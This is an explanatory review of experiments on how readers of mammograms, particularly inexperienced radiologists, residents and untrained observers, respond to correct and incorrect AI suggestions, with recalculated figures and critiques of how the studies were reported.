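# Evidence that non-expert readers of mammograms do worse when they rely on AI support

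## How mammograms are read and what AI support shows the reader

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts. Screening programmes offer it regularly to women, most of whom have no symptoms, to find breast cancer early. A reader, usually a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images), looks at the images and decides whether the woman needs further tests. Readers have had software to help them since 1998, and the current generation uses AI. About 20% of American practices use AI with mammograms, according to CBS News' *How technology is changing the detection of breast cancer*, which focuses on a radiologist who works with an AI maker.

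Several experiments suggest that AI support can mislead readers, and that it misleads less skilled readers most. But the claim that non-experts do worse when they rely on AI can mean either that they do worse when the AI is wrong than when it is right, or that they do worse with AI than without it. Suppose a reader gets 70% of cases right alone, 90% when the AI is right and 50% when the AI is wrong. She does much worse when the AI is wrong than when it is right, but she still gets more cases right with AI than without it as long as the AI is right more than half the time.

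Testing the second claim requires an unaided baseline, meaning the same readers' performance on the same cases without AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, but Diagnostic Imaging reported that they acknowledged not comparing this with reading without AI. Another problem arises when the errors come from real software. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues found that one commercial system mostly failed on the same cancers that readers missed unaided. Readers would therefore do worse on the cases the software got wrong even if they ignored it.

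In the study behind that finding, fifty experienced British screening readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, both with and without the software's marks. On average the marks made no significant difference. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that correct marks had helped readers and incorrect marks had hurt them, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out. The readers did worse with the software than without it on the cancers it left unmarked, but no worse over the whole set. So a claim that readers do worse with AI should also specify which cases it covers.

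The usual technical term, automation bias, has the same ambiguity. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies, defines it as a tendency to favour the machine's decisions over human ones. Alberdi and colleagues use the term only when people make more errors with the aid than without it. The broader sense, a tendency to favour the machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, is more useful here because it leaves open whether the tendency does net harm.

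### The screening read

A standard examination consists of two images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. The reader looks for masses, tiny specks of calcium, places where the tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern, and differences between the breasts. The reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

Many radiologists also grade what they find on a standard scale, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 means a normal examination, 2 a benign finding, 3 a probably benign one, 4 a suspicious one, and 5 a finding highly suggestive of cancer. Each category carries a recommendation, so when two readers grade the same finding differently, one may send the woman for a biopsy while the other reassures her and sends her home, as *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*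 points out. A grading error matters less when it doesn't change the recommendation. For example, a woman whose finding is graded 4 when it should be 5 will normally have a biopsy either way.

One person judges each examination in single reading, and two do in double reading. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, describe double reading in Sweden, where, if either radiologist flags an abnormality, two radiologists discuss the case and decide together. The second opinion is not always independent, because readers defer to colleagues as well as to machines. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that two readers in the British service agree more often when the first is the more experienced.

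Almost all screening mammograms are normal. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that 0.86% of those in Britain contain a cancer. In a Swiss programme, 115 cancers were found at screening in 22,673 examinations and another 15 within the following year, a combined rate of about 0.6% (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*).

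If a reader screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and recalls 45 of those 60, her sensitivity (the share of cancers that she reports) is 75%. If she passes 9,791 of the other 9,940 as normal, her specificity (the share of cancer-free cases that she passes) is 98.5%. She has missed 15 cancers and recalled 149 healthy women. ICT&health's *AI ziet gemiste borstkanker, maar klinische winst onzeker* reports similar rates, 73.8% and 98.5%, for standard double reading in a large 2026 trial. In this group, one point of specificity equals about 100 needless recalls, and ten points of sensitivity equal six cancers. A small change in one rate may or may not outweigh a large change in the other, depending on how one values a missed cancer against a false alarm.

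The rarity of cancer also changes how people read mammograms. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cancers and 50 normal cases to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Expert readers missed a much higher percentage of those cancers during screening than when they read the same cancers in a set where half the cases had cancer. Most reader studies (experiments in which several readers judge a fixed set of cases whose true state is known) use sets enriched with cancers in this way. At real prevalence (the share of cases with cancer), each reader would have to read thousands of images to see a few dozen cancers.

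The baseline therefore has to come from the same readers under the same conditions. In a study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, experienced breast radiologists double-read 758 old screening examinations, half of them cancers, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. The researchers also had the decisions the hospital's own readers had made years before.

| Who read the 758 examinations | Sensitivity | Specificity |
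|---|---|---|
| Original readers, ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

With AI, the radiologists found far more cancers than were identified in the original decisions, but 23 fewer than they had found reading without it. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women than in their unaided reading. Only the comparison with their unaided reading is evidence about the AI's effect, and it is imperfect because everyone read without AI first and may have read differently the second time for other reasons.

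### What the software puts in front of the reader

Older systems are called computer-aided detection (CAD). Their engineers specified in advance which features the software should look for, such as the shape, size or texture of a lesion. The software then placed marks, called prompts, on suspicious areas, and the reader decided what each one meant. CAD systems caught most cancers but also produced many false prompts; one study counted about two prompts per case for the leading product. Current systems use deep learning, in which the software learns the relevant features from large sets of example images, as Brady and colleagues explain. Psychologists still use "CAD" for the simulated prompts in their laboratory experiments, where the experimenter, rather than an algorithm, decides which images get a mark.

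Evidence from the CAD years therefore applies only partly to deep-learning systems. Alberdi and colleagues note that when nearly every case has a false prompt somewhere, the absence of prompts becomes more informative than their presence. Readers may then reasonably learn to treat an image without prompts as safe. They learn something different from a deep-learning system that flags few healthy women.

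The output itself takes several forms:

- **A suggested category.** The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues saw a BI-RADS category that they believed came from an AI. This hands the reader a finished answer to the same question that she has to answer.
- **Prompts on the image.** These direct attention to a place. In principle they carry no diagnosis, though readers often treat them as if they did.
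- **Scores.** The commercial system that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used gave each suspicious region a number up to 100 and took the highest number as the score for the whole examination. The display in Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* adds a risk class for the examination, with diamonds for calcium deposits and circles for soft-tissue lesions.
- **A yes/no message.** Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, put text such as "Cancer Present" beside the mammogram. Their reasoning was that a bright mark on the image captures attention automatically and can cover tissue that the reader needs to see.

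A threshold converts the AI's score into a yes or no. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used 40, a value from earlier work that matched the specificity of an average screening radiologist. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms and more missed cancers, so whoever configures the system partly determines the mix of AI errors that a reader sees. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a newer framework that also shows the reader how reliable the AI's interpretation of the mammogram is.

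Systems also differ in whether prompts appear with the image, on the reader's request, or only after she has searched the image unaided. Kunar (2022) compared these arrangements in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Some programmes use AI to replace one of two readers or to sort examinations by risk before anyone looks at them. Sorting can affect readers even if they never see a score, because a list with more cancers may change how readily they recall patients.

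### Right and wrong outputs, and the errors that follow

The AI's output for any one examination falls into one of four classes. The table applies the rates that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues measured for their AI alone, 69% sensitivity and 96% specificity, to the same 10,000 women. The results are only illustrative because a system's rates vary between populations and machines.

| AI output | Women in 10,000 | Reader error it can lead to |
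|---|---|---|
| True positive: flags a cancer | 41 | |
| False negative: does not flag a cancer | 19 | Omission error: the reader misses the cancer |
| False positive: flags a healthy woman | 398 | Commission error: the reader recalls her needlessly |
| True negative: does not flag a healthy woman | 9,542 | |

A reader makes an omission error when she misses something because the AI did not flag it, and a commission error when she makes a wrong judgement because the AI suggested it. Both are forms of over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. They appear in the data as extra misses and extra false alarms. In July 2026, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported an example of omission errors, in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave a false negative.

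Some errors don't fit neatly into these classes. A system that marks healthy tissue and leaves the cancer beside it unmarked has produced a false negative, even though the image carries a prompt. The reader may then recall the woman because of the wrong spot, and the decision is scored as correct. Alberdi and colleagues found that about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer in the British data were based on non-cancerous features, with or without CAD. An incorrect "Cancer Absent" message, or a category that is too low, is also hard to classify, because a reader who accepts it is acting on a suggestion. It makes sense to count this with the omission errors, since the result for the woman is the same as if the AI had marked nothing.

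A reader can make an omission error without being lazy. She may search less thoroughly because she expects the software to catch what she misses, but she may equally have noticed a doubtful area and decided it was normal because the software didn't prompt her. Alberdi and colleagues also suggest that a reader who knows prompts are coming may pass a borderline case on her first look that she would have recalled if she were working alone. If the case is cancer, it goes unreported even though she never changed her mind in response to the software.

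Experimental conditions are unusual compared with those in the table. The AI in the table is wrong about 4% of the time, mostly through false alarms, and only about one in eleven of the women it flags has cancer. In the experiments by Patterson and Kunar, the message was wrong on 100 of every 300 images. Experiments need many AI errors to measure how readers respond to them, so they can be used to estimate how much damage an error does but provide very little evidence about how often errors occur.

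### Who counts as a non-expert

Non-expert readers in these studies come from very different groups. The least experienced are untrained observers, usually students. Patterson and Kunar recruited members of a university panel, who saw 20 practice images and had to classify 70% of them correctly before they could start. The "cancers" were images of real masses that the researchers had pasted onto normal mammograms. Such experiments are practical because radiologists have little time and a clinic may not learn of a missed cancer for years. Patterson and Kunar also argue that all humans share the same basic principles of visual search. That seems a reasonable basis for studying where people look and when they stop, but a much weaker one for studying how they interpret an ambiguous finding, because a student with half an hour's experience has no stock of benign cases to compare it with.

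Residents (doctors in specialist training) and inexperienced radiologists have medical knowledge and answer the clinical question. They are still learning to recognize patterns and to judge how suspicious a finding must be before they act on it, and a category suggested by the AI bears directly on that judgment.

The term "non-expert" can be quite misleading for general radiologists. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes a study in which the 60 general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience and the 35 breast specialists a median of 11. The groups differed in fellowship training, an extra period of specialisation in breast imaging. The totals in DeepHealth's *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance* work out at about 6,100 examinations per reader in both groups.

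The gap in unaided skill between general radiologists and breast specialists can still be large. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2022 Korean study in which, without AI support, five general radiologists found 52.1% of the cancers and five breast specialists found 74.6%, at broadly similar specificity.

A result for one of these groups may not hold for another. When the AI fails to mark a cancer, it can lead a reader who would have found the cancer alone to miss it, but it changes nothing for a reader who would have missed it anyway. That second reader can benefit a good deal when the AI marks a cancer correctly. The risk to the first reader depends on whether she trusts her own finding when the software marks nothing, and a student, a second-year resident and a generalist with two decades of practice may differ greatly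 in this.

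## When the AI suggests the wrong category

A reader who doubts her own grading has a reason to accept the BI-RADS category that an AI suggests. Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when that category is wrong. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, taken between 2017 and 2019, each with a category that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had simulated the AI and decided which suggestions would be right and which wrong.

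The AI suggested the correct category for all ten mammograms in the training set, but the wrong one for 12 of the 40 that followed. The display looked like working software. Images accompanying the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show a program that loads a mammogram, appears to evaluate it, and presents the result with or without a heatmap, a coloured overlay that highlights parts of the image. The radiologists then chose their own category. The researchers also asked them how accurate they thought the AI was and how confident they were in the categories they chose.

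There were 11 inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and 5 very experienced readers. Press accounts differ on how much experience each group had. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives mean mammography experience of 5 months, 13 months and 129.6 months (nearly 11 years). AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives averages of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years, which look like years in radiology as a whole. Breastcancer.org's *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023) agrees with Diagnostic Imaging about the two more experienced groups but puts the inexperienced readers at zero to two months. Readers with at most two months each can't average five, so either one figure is wrong or the lower one covers only part of the group. On any of these accounts, the inexperienced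 readers were close to beginners at mammography, and the moderately experienced readers had done it for little more than a year.

### Accuracy with right and wrong suggestions

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
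| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. For the inexperienced readers, 79.7% of 28 cases plus 19.8% of 12 cases makes 24.7 correct answers out of 40, or 62%. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the exact category, so grading a category 5 finding as 4 was scored as wrong, just as grading it 2 was.

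The published percentages seem to be based on 11 cases with wrong suggestions rather than 12. If all 11 inexperienced readers graded 12 such cases, they made 132 judgements, and no whole number of correct answers out of 132 rounds to 19.8%. But 24 out of 121 does, and 121 is 11 readers times 11 cases. The figures for the other two groups also fit 11 cases and not 12. Perhaps the researchers left one case out of the analysis. That would raise the overall percentages by about a point and wouldn't affect anything else here.

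When the AI suggested the right category, the three groups performed almost equally well, and readers with a few months of mammography experience graded as well as readers with 11 years. Either the 28 cases were easy enough for anyone, or the correct suggestions helped the inexperienced readers grade better than they would have alone. The second explanation seems more likely, because unaided skill usually varies considerably with training. If so, the experiment provides indirect evidence that the AI helped beginners as well as evidence that it misled them.

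Every group did much worse on the 12 cases with wrong suggestions, but the very experienced readers were right on those cases more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. These cases accounted for about four-fifths of the overall difference between the two groups. Breastcancer.org is therefore mistaken in reporting that the radiologists' level of experience didn't matter.

A reader who copied every suggestion without looking at the mammogram would have got 28 of the 40 right, or 70%. The inexperienced and moderately experienced readers scored lower than that, and the very experienced readers scored about the same.

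The inexperienced readers rejected about a fifth of the AI's correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying it. When the suggestion was wrong, they chose the right category about a fifth of the time. Readers who disagreed with the AI equally often whether it was right or wrong would be expected to produce these numbers. The inexperienced readers may have rejected more of the wrong suggestions and then picked another wrong category, but their accuracy gives little sign that they could tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The very experienced readers could often tell, since they rejected at least 45% of the wrong suggestions and about 18% of the correct ones.

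Dratsch and colleagues also measured how far readers followed the AI when its category was too high. The average "degree of bias", where a higher number means more influence, was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. The inexperienced readers differed significantly from both other groups, although only just from the moderately experienced (P = .044). Following a category that is too high is a commission error and can lead to a needless biopsy.

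This measure is better evidence of influence than accuracy is. Readers who follow the AI make errors in the same direction as the AI, while difficulty alone can cause errors in either direction. The evidence still isn't conclusive, because beginners may grade doubtful findings too high out of caution, whatever the AI suggests. The comparison between groups also covers only categories that were too high, so it doesn't settle whether experience protects readers equally well when the AI suggests a category that is too low, which could lead to a missed cancer.

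The inexperienced readers' ratings of themselves and the AI fit the pattern. According to Diagnostic Imaging, they rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10. The AI's rating was high for a system that was right on 38 of 50 cases, but the experiment had encouraged trust in it by opening with ten correct suggestions in a row. It is reasonable for a reader who believes both ratings to defer to the AI. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that low confidence may make inexperienced readers more vulnerable to wrong suggestions. That is plausible, but the three groups differed in skill, confidence and years of practice all at once, so the data can't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of skill.

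Dratsch told RSNA that he had expected wrong suggestions to affect the less experienced radiologists and was surprised that they affected the very experienced ones too. Both inexperienced and experienced readers got faster as the experiment went on. They may have been relying more on the AI, but people usually get faster at an unfamiliar task anyway.

### Why "accuracy fell" is misleading

RSNA's account of the experiment said that inexperienced radiologists' accuracy "fell to less than 20%" when the suggestion was wrong, and that experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. Diagnostic Imaging described a "nearly 60 percent decrease" for the inexperienced group, which should be 60 percentage points. The same wording appears in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning that is otherwise careful about this evidence. Sánchez warns that the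 evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, but also writes that accuracy "fell sharply" when suggestions were incorrect.

Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, and about 20% of a different set of cases when it was wrong. The experiment didn't measure their accuracy without AI, so "fell" is misleading. Most people will take it to mean that the radiologists were 80% accurate until the AI misled them.

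The same gap could reflect very different amounts of harm. If the inexperienced readers would have graded 60% of the 12 cases correctly by themselves, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy on those cases by 40 points. If they would have graded only 25% correctly, the drop was 5 points, and the rest of the gap came from the difficulty of the cases and from the help that correct suggestions gave on the other 28.

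Much therefore depends on how the researchers picked the 12 cases, which neither the study's abstract nor RSNA's press release explains. The press release mentions a diagram of the combinations of BI-RADS categories used, so the researchers evidently planned which wrong category to pair with which true one. It is still unclear whether the 12 mammograms were as easy to grade as the other 28. If the researchers chose them at random, the two groups should be about equally difficult, although with only 12 cases they could differ considerably by chance. If the researchers preferred ambiguous mammograms, on which a wrong category would look believable, some of the gap would have existed without AI.

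The difficulty of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions is unlikely to fully explain the inexperienced readers' low accuracy on them. These readers were right 20% of the time, the same rate as guessing at random among five categories. For difficulty alone to produce that result, the mammograms would have to be so hard that these radiologists learned almost nothing from looking at them. Given this and the pull towards categories that were too high, it is reasonable to believe that the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy on those cases. The size of that effect is unknown, as is the net effect over all 40 cases.

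The pattern of errors also makes the experiment's numbers hard to apply to a clinic. The AI's suggestions were perfect for ten cases and then wrong 30% of the time. A radiologist who has used the same product for months will have seen it make mistakes, and may have learned which of its outputs to distrust. The readers in the experiment had 40 cases to notice that the AI was much less reliable than it first appeared.

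The errors were also artificial. Real software often fails on cases that people also find difficult, whereas a researcher can attach a wrong category to any mammogram, including one whose true category is fairly obvious. A wrong category on an obvious case ought to be easier to reject, so real errors might mislead readers more often than simulated ones. But readers would do badly on many of the difficult cases even without AI, so wrong suggestions there have less room to lower their accuracy. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

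### Right and wrong estimates on the same cases

One way to deal with differences in difficulty between cases is to give half of the readers a correct suggestion for a case and the other half a wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ankara University, did this with 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology.

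The residents read text descriptions and saw no images. OpenAI's language model ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional cases, each with a patient's age and history and a structured description of mammogram or ultrasound findings. Five cases were benign, five intermediate and five malignant. Two breast radiologists, with 23 and 4 years' experience, specified the cases, corrected them where necessary and agreed on the right answer to each.

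Each case came with the AI's estimated risk of malignancy, as a percentage, and a short statement interpreting it. Estimates up to 32% counted as low risk, 33% to 66% as intermediate and anything higher as high. The researchers prepared two estimates for each case, a concordant one that agreed with the radiologists' opinion and a discordant one that fell in a different category. The two differed by at least 33 percentage points, with a median difference of 41.

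The researchers then made two questionnaires, each containing all 15 cases. Every case had the right estimate in one questionnaire and the wrong estimate in the other. Residents were randomly assigned one questionnaire, so each saw every case once, with about half of the estimates wrong. For each case, they gave a BI-RADS category and chose a next step for the patient: annual screening, short-term follow-up, additional imaging or a biopsy. The researchers graded more leniently than Dratsch and colleagues did, because they treated categories 1 and 2 as equivalent, and likewise 4 and 5.

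| Residents and task | Correct with a right estimate | Correct with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, management, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage, BI-RADS category, all cases | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage, management, malignant cases | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced, management, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced, BI-RADS category, all cases | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced, management, malignant cases | 88% | 96% |

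The early-stage residents did much worse with wrong estimates than with correct ones, while the advanced residents did about equally well with both. Unlike in the earlier experiment, case difficulty can't explain the difference, since both conditions used the same 15 cases.

Early-stage residents' accuracy differed most between right and wrong AI estimates in the malignant cases, where a wrong estimate made the patient's risk look lower than it was. They chose the right management in 23 of 25 answers when the estimate was right and in 12 of 25 when it was wrong, a gap of 44 percentage points. The gaps for benign and intermediate cases were 28 and 24 points, and neither was statistically significant. But when the researchers compared the three case types directly, they found no reliable difference in how often residents adopted the AI's answer. With 25 answers per condition, the study can't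 establish that false reassurance misleads early-stage residents more than false alarm does.

The advanced residents scored slightly higher on malignant cases when the estimate was wrong (24 of 25 against 22 of 25). A difference of two answers is weak evidence, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues acknowledge that it may be random variation. They speculate that a contradiction made the residents look at the case more carefully.

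The researchers fitted a statistical model of how likely residents were to adopt the AI's wrong answer. Advanced residents' odds of doing so were about one-eleventh of early-stage residents' odds (odds ratio 0.09). The results table gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.30. The abstract gives the upper limit as 0.28, but the difference has no practical importance.

The odds ratio probably overstates the difference in susceptibility to automation bias. Even when the AI's estimate was right, early-stage residents had a management error rate of 22.7%, compared with 9.3% for advanced residents. Some of their errors under a wrong estimate would therefore have happened anyway, but would have counted as automation bias if they matched the AI's answer. The gap between each group's error rates with wrong and right estimates is more informative. It was 32 points for early-stage residents and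 about 1 point for advanced residents, which is still a large difference.

The study shares the other main weakness of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which is that nobody answered without an AI estimate. The 32-point gap therefore combines any benefit from right estimates with any harm from wrong ones. If, for example, the early-stage residents would have chosen the right management 60% of the time without AI, the right estimates helped them by 17 points and the wrong estimates hurt them by 15. The objection to "fell" also applies to the paper's description of accuracy as having "dropped" from 92.0% to 48.0% in malignant cases.

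There is some evidence that correct estimates helped. In malignant cases with a correct estimate, early-stage residents chose the right management in 23 of 25 answers (92%) but gave a correct BI-RADS category in only 11. So in at least 12 answers, a resident chose the right management without grading the finding as suspicious. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues attribute the poor grading partly to a lack of skill. A natural explanation for the good management is that residents who couldn't grade the finding relied on the AI's estimate. If so, their accuracy on these cases without AI would have been well below 92%, and wrong estimates lowered accuracy by less than the 44-point gap.

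The paper also claims that residents grade findings independently but defer to the AI when they decide what to do next. It reports that under wrong estimates, 19.4% of correct grades came with management that followed the AI's error, while the reverse, a wrong grade with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. The paper's totals rule this out. Of 150 answers under wrong estimates, 93 had the correct grade and 101 had the correct management. Since more answers had the right management than the right grade, the reverse must have been more common, by eight answers. The claim may still be true, but these figures don't support it.

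Residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Early-stage residents gave right estimates a median of 4 and wrong ones a median of 3, while advanced residents gave right estimates a 5 and wrong ones a 1. So the early-stage residents were somewhat suspicious of the wrong estimates, but often not enough to avoid the wrong decision. The advanced residents were probably protected because they already knew the answer and judged the estimate by it. A more sceptical attitude to AI doesn't explain the difference, since they trusted the right estimates more than the early-stage residents did.

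The use of text makes this more likely. A written description gives the resident observations that a radiologist would normally have to make from the image, such as the shape and edges of a mass. Someone who has learned what those terms imply can often work out the category from the description alone. That may be why wrong estimates barely affected residents in their fourth and fifth years. By contrast, the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues had to interpret images and choose the exact category, and they were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. It would be unwise to infer from the Ankara study that four years of training protect a reader from being misled by wrong suggestions.

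The study has other limits. Half of the estimates were wrong, far more than a usable product would produce, and residents who noticed may have become more suspicious than they would be in practice. The residents answered anonymously online, without supervision, so they could have taken their time or looked things up. The cases were fictional, so no biopsy could confirm the right answers. Because all the advanced residents had completed the breast rotation, the study can't show whether the rotation or the additional years made the difference.

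Residents may also respond differently if they see the AI's output only after making up their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues), ten residents graded mammograms first alone and then with AI. The AI changed the final category in only 9.7% of readings, but changed the residents' confidence in 19.2%. The 9.7% covers both right and wrong AI outputs, so it doesn't measure over-reliance, but it does suggest that residents don't readily abandon a category they have already chosen.

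### A comparison with an unaided reading

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline of readings without AI, which both of these experiments lack, though for a different kind of scan. Nine radiologists searched 20 magnetic resonance scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges in the artery wall. They read each scan once with a commercial AI system and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked something that was not an aneurysm.

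The three inexperienced readers, residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, performed worse with AI on the cases it got wrong. Without AI, they rated the locations the AI had falsely marked as certainly normal in 19 of 30 judgements. With AI, they did so in 7 of 30, and they recommended follow-up scans for 21 of these false findings instead of 9. The three very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as certainly normal both with and without AI.

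The same residents also found every aneurysm with AI, compared with 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a change that could be due to chance in such a small study. The set contained unusually many false marks, and a mark on an artery is a different kind of output from a suggested category, so the size of the effect may not carry over to mammography. But one reason readers gave for following the AI could well carry over. Two of the nine said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI marked because of the possible legal consequences, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm.

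## Untrained observers searching mammograms with computer prompts

In five experiments at the University of Warwick, Kunar and colleagues tested whether prompts on the image can mislead people the way that suggested BI-RADS categories can. Each experiment had 24 untrained participants, whose average age was between 20 and 26.

Participants saw one mammogram at a time and pressed one of two keys to indicate whether it contained a mass. The images were normal mammograms from a public database, and the researchers had pasted masses onto some of them. A mass could be anywhere in the breast, as long as it was clear to someone looking straight at it. The researchers told participants how common masses would be but gave no feedback on their answers. Participants had ten seconds per image and could take back an accidental key press.

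In Experiments 1 and 2, participants looked for the same cancer every time. In Experiments 3 to 5, they looked for any of four cancers and four benign masses, and had to say whether each mass they reported was cancerous or benign. They could start only after classifying the practice masses correctly.

Experiments 2, 4 and 5 added simulated CAD, shown as a red box. The box surrounded 60% of the cancers, was elsewhere on the image for another 20%, and was absent for the remaining 20%. About a quarter of the images without a mass also had a box. Participants knew that the box would usually highlight a mass if there was one, but could be misplaced or missing. Kunar and colleagues chose these proportions to resemble real CAD systems, which had marked 57% to 85% of cancers in earlier studies.

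### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched pictures of overlapping objects for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did.

Experiments 1 and 3, which had no CAD, found the same effect with mammograms. Participants looking for a single cancer missed 0.7% of cancers when half the images contained one and 10.2% when 2% did. Participants looking for any of eight masses missed 8.5% of cancers when half the images contained a mass and 20% when 4% did (2% cancerous and 2% benign).

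These figures exclude mistakes that participants noticed and corrected. Before corrections, the low-prevalence miss rate in Experiment 1 was 18.5%, so almost half of the initial misses were accidental responses.

The other misses have two main explanations. People may stop searching sooner when targets are rare. In Experiment 1, participants took an average of 0.93 seconds to pass a normal image at low prevalence, compared with 1.04 at high prevalence. People may also need more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. Both responses are reasonable up to a point, since a doubtful spot is less likely to be a cancer when 2% of images contain one than when half do.

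Researchers use signal detection theory to measure separately how well a person can tell targets from non-targets and how willing she is to report a target. If H is the share of targets she reports and F is the share of target-free images on which she reports a target, her ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Her criterion, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, is higher when she is more reluctant to report a target.

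*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report targets when targets were rare (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability didn't change reliably (0.13). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in reluctance, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

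Specialists show the effect too. When Evans and colleagues added cancer cases to ordinary screening, breast radiologists missed 30% of them. Six of those radiologists missed only 12% in a laboratory session where half the cases had cancer.

### Misses and false alarms with prompts

The tables below pair each CAD experiment with the experiment that used the same task without CAD. "No box" means images that had no box in a CAD experiment, not images from the experiments without CAD. The last column combines the kinds of image in the proportions participants saw.

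**Share of cancers missed**

| Task | Without CAD | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box | All cancers with CAD (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cancer, 50% prevalence (Experiments 1 and 2) | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| One cancer, 2% prevalence (Experiments 1 and 2) | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| Eight masses, 50% prevalence (Experiments 3 and 4) | 8.5% | 2.1% | 24.8% | 13.5% | 8.9% |
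| Eight masses, 50% prevalence (Experiments 3 and 5) | 8.5% | 2.6% | 17.7% | 14.6% | 8.0% |
| Eight masses, 4% prevalence (Experiments 3 and 4) | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

**Share of mass-free images on which participants reported a mass**

| Task | Without CAD | Box | No box | All mass-free images with CAD (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cancer, 50% prevalence (Experiments 1 and 2) | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
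| One cancer, 2% prevalence (Experiments 1 and 2) | 0.2% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Eight masses, 50% prevalence (Experiments 3 and 4) | 10.8% | 45.6% | 27.4% | 32.0% |
| Eight masses, 50% prevalence (Experiments 3 and 5) | 10.8% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| Eight masses, 4% prevalence (Experiments 3 and 4) | 13.1% | 47.0% | 32.2% | 35.9% |

Participants always missed the fewest cancers when the box was on the cancer. False boxes also produced more false alarms in Experiments 4 and 5, where the masses were harder to recognise. In Experiment 2, the difference in false alarms between images with and without a box could be due to chance.

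When participants were looking for one rare cancer, they missed 25.8% of cancers in images with no box, compared with 14.8% in images with a misplaced box. A likely reason is that cancer was much more common in images with a box (80 of 1,250, or 6.4%) than in images without one (20 of 3,750, or 0.5%). A participant who noticed this had good reason to pass images without a box quickly, and the low-prevalence effect would then be strongest for the cancers that the CAD had failed to mark.

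That reasoning doesn't explain Experiments 4 and 5, where participants missed more cancers with a misplaced box than with no box. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people can't keep so many possible targets in mind, so they rely on the box as a shortcut. A participant might check the boxed area, find nothing convincing and move on.

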